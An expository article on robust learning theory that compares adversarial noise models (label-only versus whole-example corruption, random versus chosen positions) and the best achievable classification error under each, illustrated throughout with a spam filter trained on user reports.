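# Why robust learning guarantees restrict what an adversary may corrupt, and what the restriction costs

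## What can an adversary change in training data, and what does a robustness guarantee promise?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives cases with their answers and produces a rule for answering new cases. Some of the answers are usually wrong, and sometimes somebody has an interest in making them wrong. Robust learning theory studies what a program can still provably achieve when part of its training data is bad. Its theorems concern an imagined adversary who may tamper with a limited share of the data in a stated way. They also cover accidental errors within the same limits, because a careless annotator or a broken sensor does no more damage than the worst adversary could. Some limit on the adversary is unavoidable, and the best-known one lets the adversary change only the answers.

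### A spam filter trained on user reports

A mail provider might train a spam filter on its users' reports. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where the features x describe a message (its words, sender and links) and the label y is +1 if the recipient reported the message as spam and −1 if not. The theoretical model also includes a clean rule c*, which gives the correct label for every message, and a distribution D, from which messages are drawn independently. The provider never observes c* or D directly.

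A shop's rival can corrupt this data by opening a few hundred accounts, subscribing to the shop's newsletter and reporting every issue as spam. The newsletter is genuine mail with its features intact, so only the label is false. A spammer can go further by writing messages, sending them to accounts he controls and leaving them unreported, which adds vocabulary of his choosing to the training set, marked as harmless. Each planted message takes the place of a genuine example, and the spammer chooses both x and y.

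The provider picks its filter from a class of rules C fixed in advance, such as all rules that add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of messages that rules in the class can sort into spam and non-spam in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and the clean rule belongs to the class, ERM gets as close to the clean rule as the provider likes, given enough clean examples. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

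"Close" has an exact meaning. The error of a filter h is the probability that it gets a fresh, genuine message wrong:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c*(x)], with x drawn from D.

### The form of a guarantee

For clean data the classical promise is Leslie Valiant's from 1984, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule has error at most ε. The robust version adds an adversary and one more term. For every clean rule c* in C, every distribution D and every adversary of the stated kind with corruption rate η,

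Pr[err(h) ≤ g(η) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

provided that the sample has at least some number of examples, which depends on ε, δ and the class.

The corruption rate η is the fraction of training examples that the adversary controls. The provider can shrink the excess error ε and the failure probability δ by collecting more reports. But more data may not shrink g(η), the term for the damage the adversary does at rate η, because a sample twice as large also contains twice as many corrupted examples. Most of the theory is about how small g can be for each kind of adversary.

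The probability is taken over everything random in the process: which messages arrived, which of them the adversary could change, and any random choices the adversary or the learner made. The bound must hold for every strategy the rules allow, not just on average over strategies. This includes strategies designed by someone who knows the learning algorithm, so the proof does not rely on keeping the algorithm secret.

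A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every D, and distribution-specific if it holds only for one known distribution or a family of them. A distribution-specific guarantee is weaker but may allow a smaller g. A mail provider that knows well what ordinary mail looks like might accept one.

Such a guarantee does not require the learner to identify the false examples. It bounds the average error over mail, so a filter with 2% error may still block every message from one particular bank. It also assumes that D is the same in training and in use, so it does not apply if the character of genuine mail changes next year or a spammer disguises a message to get past the finished filter.

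### Error against which labels?

The provider can count how often a filter disagrees with the reports it has collected, but not how often the filter is wrong, because some of the reports are lies. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls error against honest examples *risk* and the same calculation on examples that may be corrupt the *disagreement rate*. His learning criterion uses corrupt examples for training and honest ones for judging the result.

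In the newsletter case, for instance, a filter that blocked the newsletter would get credit for it if the rival's false reports counted as correct answers. The disagreement rate would be the right target if the provider wanted to predict which messages people will report, maliciously or not, but a spam filter is meant to identify spam.

How far the disagreement rate diverges from the true error depends on how the false labels arise. Suppose first that each label flips at random with probability η. A filter with true error r disagrees with a label if the filter is wrong and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − η)r, or if the filter is right and the label is flipped, which has probability η(1 − r). The disagreement rate is the sum, η + (1 − 2η)r. For any η below one half, this increases with r, so the filter with the lowest disagreement rate also has the lowest true error. Random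 flips shrink the differences between filters' disagreement rates, but given enough data, ERM still finds the filter with the lowest true error.

A purposeful adversary can reverse the order. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 training messages are shop newsletters, all of them legitimate, and every rule in the class treats newsletters alike. The adversary can change 700 labels, and it marks 700 newsletters as spam. The correct filter now disagrees with 700 labels. A filter that blocks all newsletters and makes no other mistakes disagrees with only 500, so ERM selects it over the correct filter, although it misclassifies 12% of correctly labeled mail. Diochnos proves that this kind of attack works against a family of rules that depend only on how many of the yes-or-no features are "yes". The adversary sorts the inputs into groups that the rules cannot split and flips a bare majority of the labels in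 each group it targets.

If an adversary changes only labels, and changes them on at most a fraction η of messages, then any filter's error on the clean labels and its error on the corrupted labels differ by at most η. The newsletter attack reaches that limit exactly (5% against 12%, with η at 7%). A gap of that size is enough to change which algorithm is best. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that both measures are used for the same kind of label corruption, and that plain ERM is optimal under one but not the other. Two theorems with the same η may therefore guarantee different things, so the first thing to check is which labels the error refers to.

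### Three questions about the adversary

Researchers have defined a good many adversaries, under names that give little away. Three questions sort them.

The two main kinds of corruption differ in what the adversary may change. Label-only corruption lets it alter the label y but not the features x, as in the false reports. Whole-example corruption lets it replace both, as in the planted messages. Other kinds are possible, such as altering the features while the label stays correct for the altered message.

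An adversary may be able to tamper with examples at random positions or at chosen positions. With random positions, each example is independently open to tampering with a fixed probability. With chosen positions, the adversary picks which examples to corrupt. The newsletter attack needed chosen positions. If 700 tampering opportunities were spread at random over 10,000 messages, only about 84 would fall on the 1,200 newsletters, far too few to outnumber the honest reports.

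An adversary that corrupts whole examples can also remove data if it chooses which positions to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this adversary as first deleting a fraction η of the data and then adding the same amount of its own. With random positions, the adversary can in effect only add. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 messages show a new type of fraud and the corruption rate is 7%. An adversary that chooses positions can delete all 40 and have most of its allowance left. With random positions, it removes only about three of them, and to hide the rest it must add copies that contradict them, which a learner can notice.

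Diochnos uses "noise" only for corruption at random positions and "poisoning" for corruption at positions the adversary chooses, but most of the theoretical literature uses "noise" for both.

Adversaries differ in how much of the training set they see before deciding what to corrupt. An oblivious adversary fixes its strategy before any messages arrive, while an adaptive one reads the whole training set first. An intermediate adversary works through the messages as they arrive, knowing the earlier ones but none of the later ones.

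The oldest model in the table below is Peter Huber's 1964 model of contaminated samples, which comes from statistics. Valiant defined malicious noise in 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's random classification noise and Robert Sloan's malicious version of it date from 1988. David Haussler in 1992, and Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie in 1994, developed agnostic learning, which drops the assumption that some rule in the class fits the labels perfectly. The strongest adversary in the table comes from *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002). The label noise named after Pascal Massart comes from his 2006 paper with Élodie Nédélec.

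| Model | Definition in one line | May change | Positions | Sees the sample first? | Originating paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2 | Label | Random | No; flips are automatic | Angluin and Laird, 1988 |
| Massart noise | Each label flips independently with a probability that varies with x but stays under a bound below 1/2 | Label | Random, at a rate that depends on x | No; flips are automatic | Massart and Nédélec, 2006 |
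| Malicious classification noise | With probability η per example, the adversary may return either label | Label | Random | Earlier examples only | Sloan, 1988 |
| Agnostic noise | The adversary fixes a labelling that differs from c* on at most a fraction η of D, and all labels follow it | Label | Chosen, in advance | No | Haussler, 1992; Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994 |
| Nasty classification noise | The adversary picks about a fraction η of the sample and flips those labels | Label | Chosen | Yes | Bshouty and colleagues, 2002 |
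| Huber contamination | Each example comes with probability η from a distribution that the adversary fixed beforehand | Whole example | Random | No | Huber, 1964 |
| Malicious noise | With probability η per example, the adversary may substitute any pair (x, y) | Whole example | Random | Earlier examples only | Valiant, 1985 |
| Nasty noise | The adversary picks about a fraction η of the sample and substitutes any pairs | Whole example | Chosen | Yes | Bshouty and colleagues, 2002 |

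In the two nasty rows, "about" means that the number of corrupted examples follows a binomial distribution, as if a coin with bias η were tossed for each example. With 10,000 messages and η at 7%, the number is usually within fifty or so of 700. The adversary may corrupt more examples in the samples where corruption does the most damage, as long as the count still follows the binomial distribution overall. The count has the same distribution under malicious noise, which makes the two models easy to compare.

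Several rows are special cases of others. A malicious classification adversary that flips a label at every opportunity produces random classification noise, and one that decides whether to flip using a fixed probability for each type of message produces Massart noise. In both cases, correct labels remain the majority for every type of message. Agnostic noise does not guarantee this because its limit applies to all mail together, so every label on one type of message may be false if that type is rare enough.

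The third question, whether the adversary sees the sample, matters less than the other two. It is the main difference between agnostic noise and nasty classification noise, and Blanc cites a recent proof, by himself and Gregory Valiant, that a learner for the first can be turned into a learner for the second with a polynomial increase in data and computing time. Results for one therefore usually apply to the other. Nasty noise also has an oblivious counterpart, in which the adversary replaces the clean distribution of examples with any other within total variation distance η (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event). Blanc and colleagues use the same proof to transfer results between nasty noise and this counterpart.

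The remaining differences are what the adversary can change in an example and which examples it can corrupt, and published comparisons do not always separate the two. Malicious classification noise and nasty noise, for example, differ in both, so a gap between their error bounds is weak evidence of how much intact features help. A fair test of the label-only assumption keeps the way corrupted examples are selected the same, comparing malicious classification noise with malicious noise, or nasty classification noise with nasty noise.

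## Why is some restriction on the corruption needed at all?

An adversary with no limits could replace the whole training set, leaving the learner with no information about the clean rule. Far less corruption can also make learning fail. Suppose either of two rules could be the clean one, and the adversary can corrupt the data so that it looks the same under both. The learner then produces the same filter in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. A larger sample does not help, because the extra examples look the same too. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, turned this observation into a proof technique, which they called the method of induced distributions after the distribution that the clean data and the adversary jointly produce.

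### Two rules and one data set

Their theorem concerns malicious noise, in which the adversary corrupts whole examples at random positions. The original proof uses four points and separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a version with a single source and two points, u and v.

In the spam case, let rule c₁ flag every message that contains the words "free" and "offer", and let rule c₂ flag only those that also contain "click". Message u contains all three words, so both rules flag it. Message v contains "free" and "offer" but not "click", so only c₁ flags it. Let D produce u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. The learner's total error must be below ε, including any part that more data would not reduce. A filter that misclassifies v has error at least ε, so the learner succeeds only if its filter classifies v correctly.

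The adversary needs a single move. Each time chance lets it corrupt an example, it substitutes v with the wrong label. The learner then receives three kinds of example, with these probabilities:

| Example received | If c₁ is the clean rule | If c₂ is the clean rule |
|---|---|---|
| u, marked spam | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v, marked spam | (1 − η)ε, all honest | η, all planted |
| v, marked legitimate | η, all planted | (1 − η)ε, all honest |

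The two columns contain the same numbers when (1 − η)ε = η, which rearranges to

η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this corruption rate, a learner that classifies v correctly with probability 1 − δ when c₁ is the clean rule must misclassify it with probability 1 − δ when c₂ is the clean rule. If the rate is higher, the adversary can leave some of the examples it controls honest, which lowers the effective rate to ε/(1 + ε). Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error below ε unless the corruption rate η is below ε/(1 + ε).

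Solving for ε instead gives η/(1 − η), the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at a known corruption rate η. With η = 0.1, this is about 0.111. Out of 10,000 messages, about 8,000 are copies of u, 1,000 are copies of v marked as spam and 1,000 are copies of v marked as legitimate. The labels on v would still be evenly split with ten million messages. Kearns and Li's rough interpretation is that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% corruption.

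The figure of 0.111 applies to deterministic hypotheses. A randomised hypothesis that labels v by a fair coin toss has error 0.056 whichever rule is the clean one. Kearns and Li remark that all their results carry over to randomised hypotheses, but the coin toss shows that this theorem does not. Blanc and colleagues state the η/(1 − η) bound for deterministic rules only. Randomising halves the error in this example, but the error still does not shrink as data accumulates.

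Kearns and Li's model gives the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner's internal state, but the proof uses neither. Its adversary only repeats one fixed response, which it could have chosen before any mail arrived, so the proof would still hold if the adversary could not see the data or the algorithm. The class only has to contain two rules that agree on one point and disagree on another, as almost any useful class does.

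Statisticians use a more general form of the same argument. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) states that Huber contamination at rate η can hide the difference between any two distributions whose total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). In the spam example, the labelled data under c₁ and under c₂ differ only at v, so their distance is ε and the general condition reduces to Kearns and Li's threshold. An adversary that chooses which examples to corrupt can hide a larger difference, because it can also delete examples. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives a two-line proof for distances up to 2η, in which the adversary shows the learner an equal mixture of the two distributions, which lies within η of each.

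### Why one half is the limit

Total variation distance never exceeds 1. At η = 1/2, both η/(1 − η) and 2η equal 1, so the adversary can hide the difference between any two distributions. It fills half of the training set with examples from another distribution, and the learner cannot tell which half is genuine. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) accordingly gives its lower bound for every corruption rate strictly below one half. One part of the bound reflects a smaller effective sample, which more data can make up for, and the other comes from pairs of Gaussian distributions that the adversary can make indistinguishable.

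Even if an adversary changes only labels and leaves all the features genuine, the limit on corruption is still one half. If each label flips with probability η = 1/2, the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the clean rule. A filter with true error r disagrees with randomly flipped labels at rate η + (1 − 2η)r, which is then 1/2 for every r, so a perfect filter and a useless one fit the data equally well.

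The information fades gradually as η approaches one half. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's result that, for a finite class H, ERM reaches error below ε under random flips if the sample has at least

2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. Compared with the same formula at η = 0, the required sample is about 1.6 times as large at η = 0.1, 25 times at 0.4 and 2,500 times at 0.49. At one half the formula has no finite value. An adversary that may flip labels at a rate above one half can decline some of its opportunities and produce exact coin tosses.

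Even a learner's ability to tolerate random label flips at rates below one half depends on seeing both classes. If a provider trains only on messages that users reported as spam, a false report adds a legitimate message to the collection, much as a planted example would. The provider never sees the many correctly labeled copies of that message that would outnumber the false one. Kearns and Li prove that for such one-class learners, the tolerable rate of ordinary label noise falls below ε/(1 + ε), the same threshold as for malicious noise, if the class of possible rules contains two that each flag something the other lets through.

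### What each restriction blocks

The two-rule argument works only if the rules differ on a group of cases large enough to matter and the adversary can produce as much false evidence about that group as there is honest evidence.

A limit on the number of corrupted examples prevents the adversary from matching the honest evidence about large groups. At η = 0.1, for example, it cannot do so for a kind of message that makes up 30% of the mail. It can still do so for small groups, but in classification a small group can add no more than its own probability to the error, so the limit is enough for a guarantee. Kearns and Li showed that, with a large enough sample, any rule that comes close to minimising disagreements has error below ε if η is under ε/4. Blanc and colleagues note that exhaustive search achieves an error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise, for every class that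 is learnable from clean data. The search may take impossibly long, but it does not require the features to be intact.

The same limit is not enough for estimating an average. Moving 1% of a distribution's probability to a value 100 million higher raises the mean by one million, and moving it further raises the mean without bound. Two possible clean distributions can therefore be almost identical but have means arbitrarily far apart. To prevent this, researchers also assume that the clean data has a property, such as bounded moments, that restricts how much probability can lie far from the centre.

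Restricting the positions or restricting the corruption to labels does not block the argument on its own, but the two together do. In the example with η = 0.1, about 1,111 of 10,000 clean messages are copies of v, and the adversary can corrupt about 1,000 messages:

- If it may replace whole examples at random positions, it converts the copies of u that it is allowed to corrupt into false copies of v, and the evidence stands at 1,000 against 1,000.
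- If it may change only labels but chooses the positions, it flips about 556 of the labels on v. This also produces an even split, with allowance to spare.
- If it may change only labels at random positions, it gets access to about 111 copies of v. The honest labels win by 1,000 to 111.

In the last case, the adversary cannot bring in false evidence from elsewhere or concentrate its flips on v, so it needs a flip rate of one half to balance the labels.

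An assumption about the clean data blocks the argument only if it removes the pair of rules that the adversary exploits. Knowing D does not remove that pair. If a learner knows that v should make up 11% of the mail but finds that v makes up 20%, it can infer that somebody has planted copies of v. It cannot tell whether the planted copies are the ones marked spam or the ones marked legitimate. It would help to know that no two candidate rules differ only on a small group, or that any small group resembles enough other clean data for the learner to judge it by its neighbours.

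### Reasons for assuming that only labels change

Limiting how many examples an adversary may corrupt already makes classification possible in principle, so the further assumption that it corrupts only labels needs a separate justification. Kearns and Li were sceptical of such assumptions. They thought it inconsistent to require an algorithm to work for any distribution, as Valiant's framework does, and then assume that errors have a "nice" form. They gave the example of a hardware fault, which may be rare but can corrupt a record in unpredictable ways. They also explained that label noise is much easier to handle because a mislabelled example still comes from the natural distribution of cases, whereas a malicious adversary can insert many cases that would never occur in clean data.

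Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, defends the assumption that only labels are corrupted, partly by pointing to where the data comes from. Companies collect labels from "Report Spam" buttons and from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, and some of the answers come from spammers and bots. This argument applies only to particular data sources, and it depends on nobody tampering with the features there.

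Talwar's proof also shows mathematically what intact features contribute. The classifiers are linear and minimise the hinge loss, a penalty that is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily for the rest. Each example with a positive penalty pulls the boundary in a direction that depends on its features and label, and at the minimum the pulls balance. Talwar assumes a margin γ, which is an empty band around the true boundary. He also assumes that most clean examples have many clean neighbours, meaning that a thin slice of the feature space around each one contains a sizeable share of the data. Suppose the trained classifier gets one of these examples wrong. Its neighbours then all pull against the mistake, with a combined strength proportional to γ and to their number. The classifier can make this mistake only if the corrupted examples pull at least as hard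 the other way.

An adversary that controls the features can place all its examples at the same point, so their pulls add up in full. The proof then tolerates a corruption rate proportional to γ, which is usually small. If the adversary can only flip labels, its examples keep features from the clean distribution. When these features are spread evenly over d dimensions, their pulls point in different directions and mostly cancel, which shrinks the total by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 features and 70,000 corrupted examples, the combined pull is on the order of 700 instead of 70,000. Talwar concludes that if the margin is at least a constant multiple of 1/√d, the adversary can flip a constant fraction of the labels, of its choice, with almost no effect on accuracy. The error on clean data can be far below η/(1 − η).

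The guarantee depends partly on assumptions about the clean data, which exclude small isolated groups like v. The weaker result for whole-example corruption is a limit on what this method can prove about hinge loss, and it doesn't show that every learner would fail at higher corruption rates.

For neural networks, the choice of restriction depended more on what anyone could prove at the time. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) studies small networks that predict a number. The adversary may alter every label in the training set, but each by at most a fixed amount θ, so the limit is on the size of the changes rather than their number. The algorithm repeatedly compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts the network's weights, and it ends up within a distance of the true weights that is proportional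 to θ.

The two-truths argument also applies here, so the error cannot vanish. If a false network's outputs differ from the true network's by at most θ on every input, the adversary can add the difference to each label without changing any features. The corrupted data then fit the false network perfectly, and any algorithm that learns correctly from clean data will learn the false network. Karmakar and colleagues use this attack to show that their guarantee is close to the best possible in the worst case, up to constants.

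Intact features make the proof's calculation possible. The proof tracks the expected distance between the current weights and the true ones, using the average size of the features, higher moments up to the fourth, and the assumption that x and −x are equally likely. These properties of the clean distribution also hold for the training data only because the adversary does not change x. To the authors' knowledge, earlier theory on training networks with corrupted data covered only networks of essentially infinite width. They list corruption of the inputs as a problem for future work, and nothing in their paper suggests that it is impossible to solve.

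## How much accuracy does label-only corruption save in classification?

For classification with two labels, researchers now know the lowest error that a learner with unlimited computing time can guarantee under each main kind of corruption. The last figures came in April 2026, when Blanc determined what randomised hypotheses can achieve. The table gives the damage term g(η), the error that remains however many examples the learner collects, with values for η = 0.1 in brackets.

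| | Random positions | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Only labels change** | *Malicious classification noise.* Zero for any η below 1/2, even with deterministic hypotheses | *Nasty classification noise.* Deterministic: 2η (0.2). Randomised: η (0.1) |
| **Whole examples change** | *Malicious noise.* Deterministic: η/(1 − η) (0.111). Randomised: half of that (0.056) | *Nasty noise.* Deterministic: 2η (0.2). Randomised: 1.5η (0.15), or η (0.1) if the learner knows the distribution of features |

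Comparing the two rows in each column shows how much intact features reduce the error. They eliminate it when the corrupted positions are random. When the adversary chooses the positions, intact features don't reduce the error of a deterministic hypothesis, and they reduce that of a randomised one by at most a third.

Whether the adversary chooses the positions it corrupts can matter more than what it changes there. A learner has a worse guarantee against false labels at chosen positions (0.2 or 0.1) than against entirely fabricated examples at random positions (0.111 or 0.056). A mail provider might therefore gain more from controlling who labels which messages than from protecting the features. If it sent each message to a randomly chosen user for labelling, and a tenth of its users were hostile, those users could lie only about the messages they received. The rival who reports every issue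 of a shop's newsletter could no longer concentrate his false reports on it.

### Labels at random positions

Sloan showed in 1988 that ERM reaches any desired accuracy under malicious classification noise, even though the adversary may choose which labels to flip among those it can corrupt. Diochnos's proof compares this adversary with random label flips.

Suppose the training set is corrupted in two steps. First, every label open to tampering flips, as under random classification noise. Then the adversary restores the labels it would rather leave correct. After the first step, if the sample is large enough, the clean rule disagrees with fewer labels than any filter with true error ε or more. Restoring a label removes one disagreement from the clean rule. A bad filter also loses one disagreement if it classifies that message correctly, so the gap stays the same. If it classifies the message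 wrongly, it gains a disagreement and the gap grows by two.

Declining to flip a label therefore never helps the adversary against ERM, and the sample size that suffices for random flips suffices here too. At η = 0.1, the formula gives about 550,000 examples for choosing among a million filters with an error below 1% and 95% confidence. Diochnos calls the word "malicious" a little paradoxical for this model, since its adversary generally produces fewer false labels than random noise at the same rate.

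In the model, the adversary sees only earlier examples when it decides on a label, but the proof also works without that limit. The comparison holds for any set of restored labels, including one chosen after reading the whole sample. However, the positions must be random, so that correct labels keep their majority on every type of message.

### Labels at chosen positions

If the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, it can destroy that majority on one type of message. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz used this in 2002 to show that no deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error below 2η. Suppose a single message v makes up 20% of the mail and two candidate rules disagree only on v. Of 10,000 training messages, about 2,000 are copies of v. With η = 0.1, the adversary can flip 1,000 of their labels, which leaves an even split whichever rule is correct. A deterministic filter must give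 v one answer, so its error is 0.2, or 2η, under one of the two rules.

ERM does no worse than this. The clean rule disagrees with at most 1,000 of the labels, so the filter that ERM selects also disagrees with at most 1,000. Wherever the two differ, one of them contradicts the label, so they differ on at most 2,000 messages, or 20%.

A filter that tosses a fair coin on v has error 0.1 under either rule. No other filter can do better against both, because its errors under the two rules add up to 0.2. The difficulty is to match this figure for every class and every attack, when the learner does not know where the adversary has struck. Blanc does so with a filter h that satisfies the following condition for every rule c in the class:

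Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ Pr[y ≠ c(x)] + ε.

The filter must be about as close to each rule as the reported labels are. The learner doesn't need to know which rule is the clean one, because the condition covers every rule. The reported labels differ from the clean rule on at most a fraction η of messages, so the filter's error is at most η + ε.

To show that such a filter exists, Blanc treats the problem as a game in which the learner picks a filter and an opponent picks the rule that the filter handles worst. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a learner who moves first and may randomise can do as well as one who moves second and knows the probability with which the opponent will draw each rule. The learner who moves second can take a majority vote of the rules, weighted by those probabilities. If rules with 70% of the probability flag a message, the learner flags it and agrees with the drawn rule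 70% of the time. The reported label agrees 70% of the time if it is "spam" and 30% if it is not. The majority vote is therefore at least as close to the drawn rule, on average, as the reported labels are, whatever the adversary did to them.

The filter must also work on new messages. Memorising the reported labels would meet the condition on the training set but give no guarantee for other mail. Blanc restricts the learner to mixtures of majority votes, each over on the order of 1/ε² rules. This keeps the filters simple enough that a sample of roughly d/ε⁴ examples suffices, where d is the VC dimension of the class, ignoring logarithmic factors. Accepting 1.01η in place of η reduces the requirement to about d/ε examples.

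The same condition appears in research on algorithmic fairness as multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor to be unbiased on average over each of many groups. Blanc proves that the two requirements are equivalent for agnostic noise, in which the adversary chooses its false labelling in advance.

The majority votes are necessary because a mixture of rules from the class can have a much higher error. Suppose there are ten equally common types of message, one of which is spam, and every rule in the class flags exactly one type. With η = 0.1, the adversary can relabel all the spam as legitimate, so the learner sees no messages labelled as spam. If the learner picks one of the ten rules at random, it picks the right one with probability 1/10. Otherwise it misclassifies two types, the real spam and the type it wrongly flags, so its average error is 0.18. A majority vote of three different rules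 has an error of only 0.1, because no type gets more than one vote and so nothing is flagged.

### Whole examples at random positions

Under malicious noise, Kearns and Li's two-rule argument gives an error of η/(1 − η) for a deterministic learner, and tossing a coin on the disputed message halves it. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can go below half the deterministic error, but they reached that limit only with a sample larger than the number of possible messages. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic error, or 0.095 at η = 0.1. Until this year, nobody knew whether a learner could reach half for every class with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc's learner does so with a sample of order d/ε², which lowers the error at η = 0.1 to 0.056.

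Because the features may be false, this learner uses a different condition. For every rule c in the class, the filter's expected number of mistakes on the examples c fits must be at most half the number of examples c does not fit. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are planted. The clean rule fits all 9,000 honest examples, so it fails to fit at most 1,000. The filter's expected number of mistakes on the honest examples is therefore at most 500, an error rate of about 0.056.

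The minimax argument again shows that such a filter exists, but the learner's best reply is no longer a majority vote. If rules that together have 60% of the probability flag a message, the filter must flag it with a probability between 67% and 75%, whereas the majority vote used for label-only corruption would always flag it.

This difference means that the assumption about the adversary affects which algorithm the learner should run. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 training messages are copies of v, with 2,000 marked as spam and 1,000 as legitimate. Two explanations are possible:

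- With whole-example corruption at random positions and η = 0.1, v could be spam and the 1,000 contrary copies could be planted. The filter keeps its error to 0.056 only if it flags v at least three quarters of the time.
- With label-only corruption at chosen positions and η = 0.2, v could be legitimate and the 2,000 spam labels could be false. The filter keeps its error to 0.2 only if it flags v at most two thirds of the time.

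No single learner can meet both requirements unless it is given the kind of corruption or its rate. Deterministic learners do not have this problem, since ERM is optimal for them under malicious, nasty and agnostic noise. A provider unsure whether its features are intact can run the learner designed for malicious noise. If the adversary turns out to have corrupted only labels, at positions it chose, that learner's guarantee is 1.5η, worse than the best possible η but better than ERM's 2η.

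### Whole examples at chosen positions

An adversary that picks which examples to replace can delete honest examples as well as add false ones. The learner for malicious noise still makes at most 500 mistakes on the 9,000 honest examples that survive. It may also be wrong about all 1,000 that the adversary deleted, for a total of up to 1,500 mistakes out of 10,000, an error rate of 1.5η.

This calculation is a special case of a general conversion by Blanc and colleagues, which turns a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Setting τ = η/(1 − η) gives the 2η for deterministic hypotheses, and halving that τ gives 1.5η. Blanc and colleagues left open whether randomised hypotheses could reduce the added error. Bshouty and colleagues had shown only that no learner can guarantee an error below η, so the lowest error a learner could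 guarantee might have been anywhere from η to 1.5η.

Blanc proves that 1.5η is the best possible when the learner does not know the distribution of mail. In a spam-filtering version of his construction, there are 1,003 types of message, all messages of one type have identical features, and the class contains a rule for every way of labeling the types as spam or not spam. The 10,000 clean messages include 1,000 invoices, 992 newsletters and eight messages of each of the other 1,001 types. With η = 0.1, the adversary may corrupt 1,000 messages, and it chooses the invoices. It mislabels eight of them and replaces the other 992 with mislabeled newsletters.

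| Type of message | Clean data | Data the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1,000, correctly labelled | 8, all wrongly labelled |
| Newsletters | 992, correctly labelled | 1,984, half wrongly labelled |
| Each of the other 1,001 types | 8, correctly labelled | 8, correctly labelled |

The learner can do no better than guess at random on newsletters, so it makes 496 mistakes on them on average. It also sees 1,002 types with eight consistently labelled messages each. One of these types, the invoices, has the wrong label, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest. Distrusting all 1,002 types would cause far more mistakes, since the other 1,001 account for 80% of genuine mail. The learner therefore does best to believe the labels, and it gets all 1,000 invoices wrong. Its error is 0.1496, just under 1.5η, and approaches 1.5η as the number of types grows. More training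 data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

The attack depends on hiding how common invoices are from the learner, and a *trusted unlabelled sample* (genuine messages without labels) would reveal this. About 10% of the messages in such a sample are invoices, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the training data. The learner can infer that the adversary has removed nearly all the invoices, so the labels on the eight that remain are weak evidence. If it tosses a coin for both invoices and newsletters, its error is 0.0996, which is within the limit of η.

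Blanc extends this reasoning to every class with finite VC dimension. For each candidate rule c, his learner estimates the least corruption that could have produced the training data if c were the clean rule. Contradicted labels are one kind of evidence, and an excess of some group of messages is another. For a group F, the estimate is

Pr[c(x) ≠ y or x is in F], over the training data, minus Pr[x is in F], over genuine mail.

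Suppose F makes up 5% of genuine mail but 9% of the training data, and c contradicts the labels on another 6% of the training data, all outside F. If c is the clean rule, the adversary must have corrupted at least 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10% of the examples. The learner takes the largest such estimate over many groups, and Blanc's full version also allows a message to belong to a group with some probability. The learner then looks for a filter whose distance from each rule is at most the corruption estimated for that rule. The estimate for the clean rule cannot exceed η by more than sampling error, so the filter's error is at most about η.

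The unlabelled sample needs roughly d/ε⁴ messages, more than the d/ε² labelled examples the method uses. It lowers the best achievable error, but only if the messages are genuine. Stripping the labels from the training set would not provide such a sample, because the planted messages would still be there. A random draw from all delivered mail would fail for the same reason if spammers control some of the accounts. The provider would have to draw the sample from accounts it knows to be real.

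When the adversary can change only labels, the training features are a trusted unlabelled sample. This is why η appears in both cells of the right-hand column. When the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, a separate collection of clean, unlabelled mail would help a learner with unlimited computing time at least as much as the label-only assumption does.

Without such a collection, the factor of 1.5 can determine whether learning is worthwhile. A filter that labels each message by coin toss has error 1/2. Once η reaches 1/3, the best guarantee under nasty noise with an unknown distribution is no better than that, while label-only corruption at the same rate still allows a guarantee of 1/3.

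### Conditions behind the figures

Each nonzero figure in the table is a worst case, reached for some classes and some distributions of mail. For instance, the deterministic floor of 2η comes from one message that makes up a fifth of the provider's mail. Blanc points out that without such heavy points, a deterministic filter can do about as well as a randomised one. It can toss the coin once for each possible message and reuse the result whenever that message arrives. Few personal emails repeat word for word, so the higher deterministic figures would matter mainly for bulk mail.

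ERM's error can still reach about 2η when no message repeats, because the rules in a class may be unable to tell different messages apart. In Diochnos's attack on rules that only count "yes" features, every input is extremely rare, yet an adversary who can flip slightly more than ε/2 of the labels can push ERM's error to ε. A filter from outside the class could use prearranged coin tosses to split each group of inputs that the rules treat alike, and get only about half of each group wrong.

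All the figures assume two labels and the 0–1 loss, which counts every mistake equally. An email provider that would rather let ten spam messages through than block one genuine invoice needs a different calculation.

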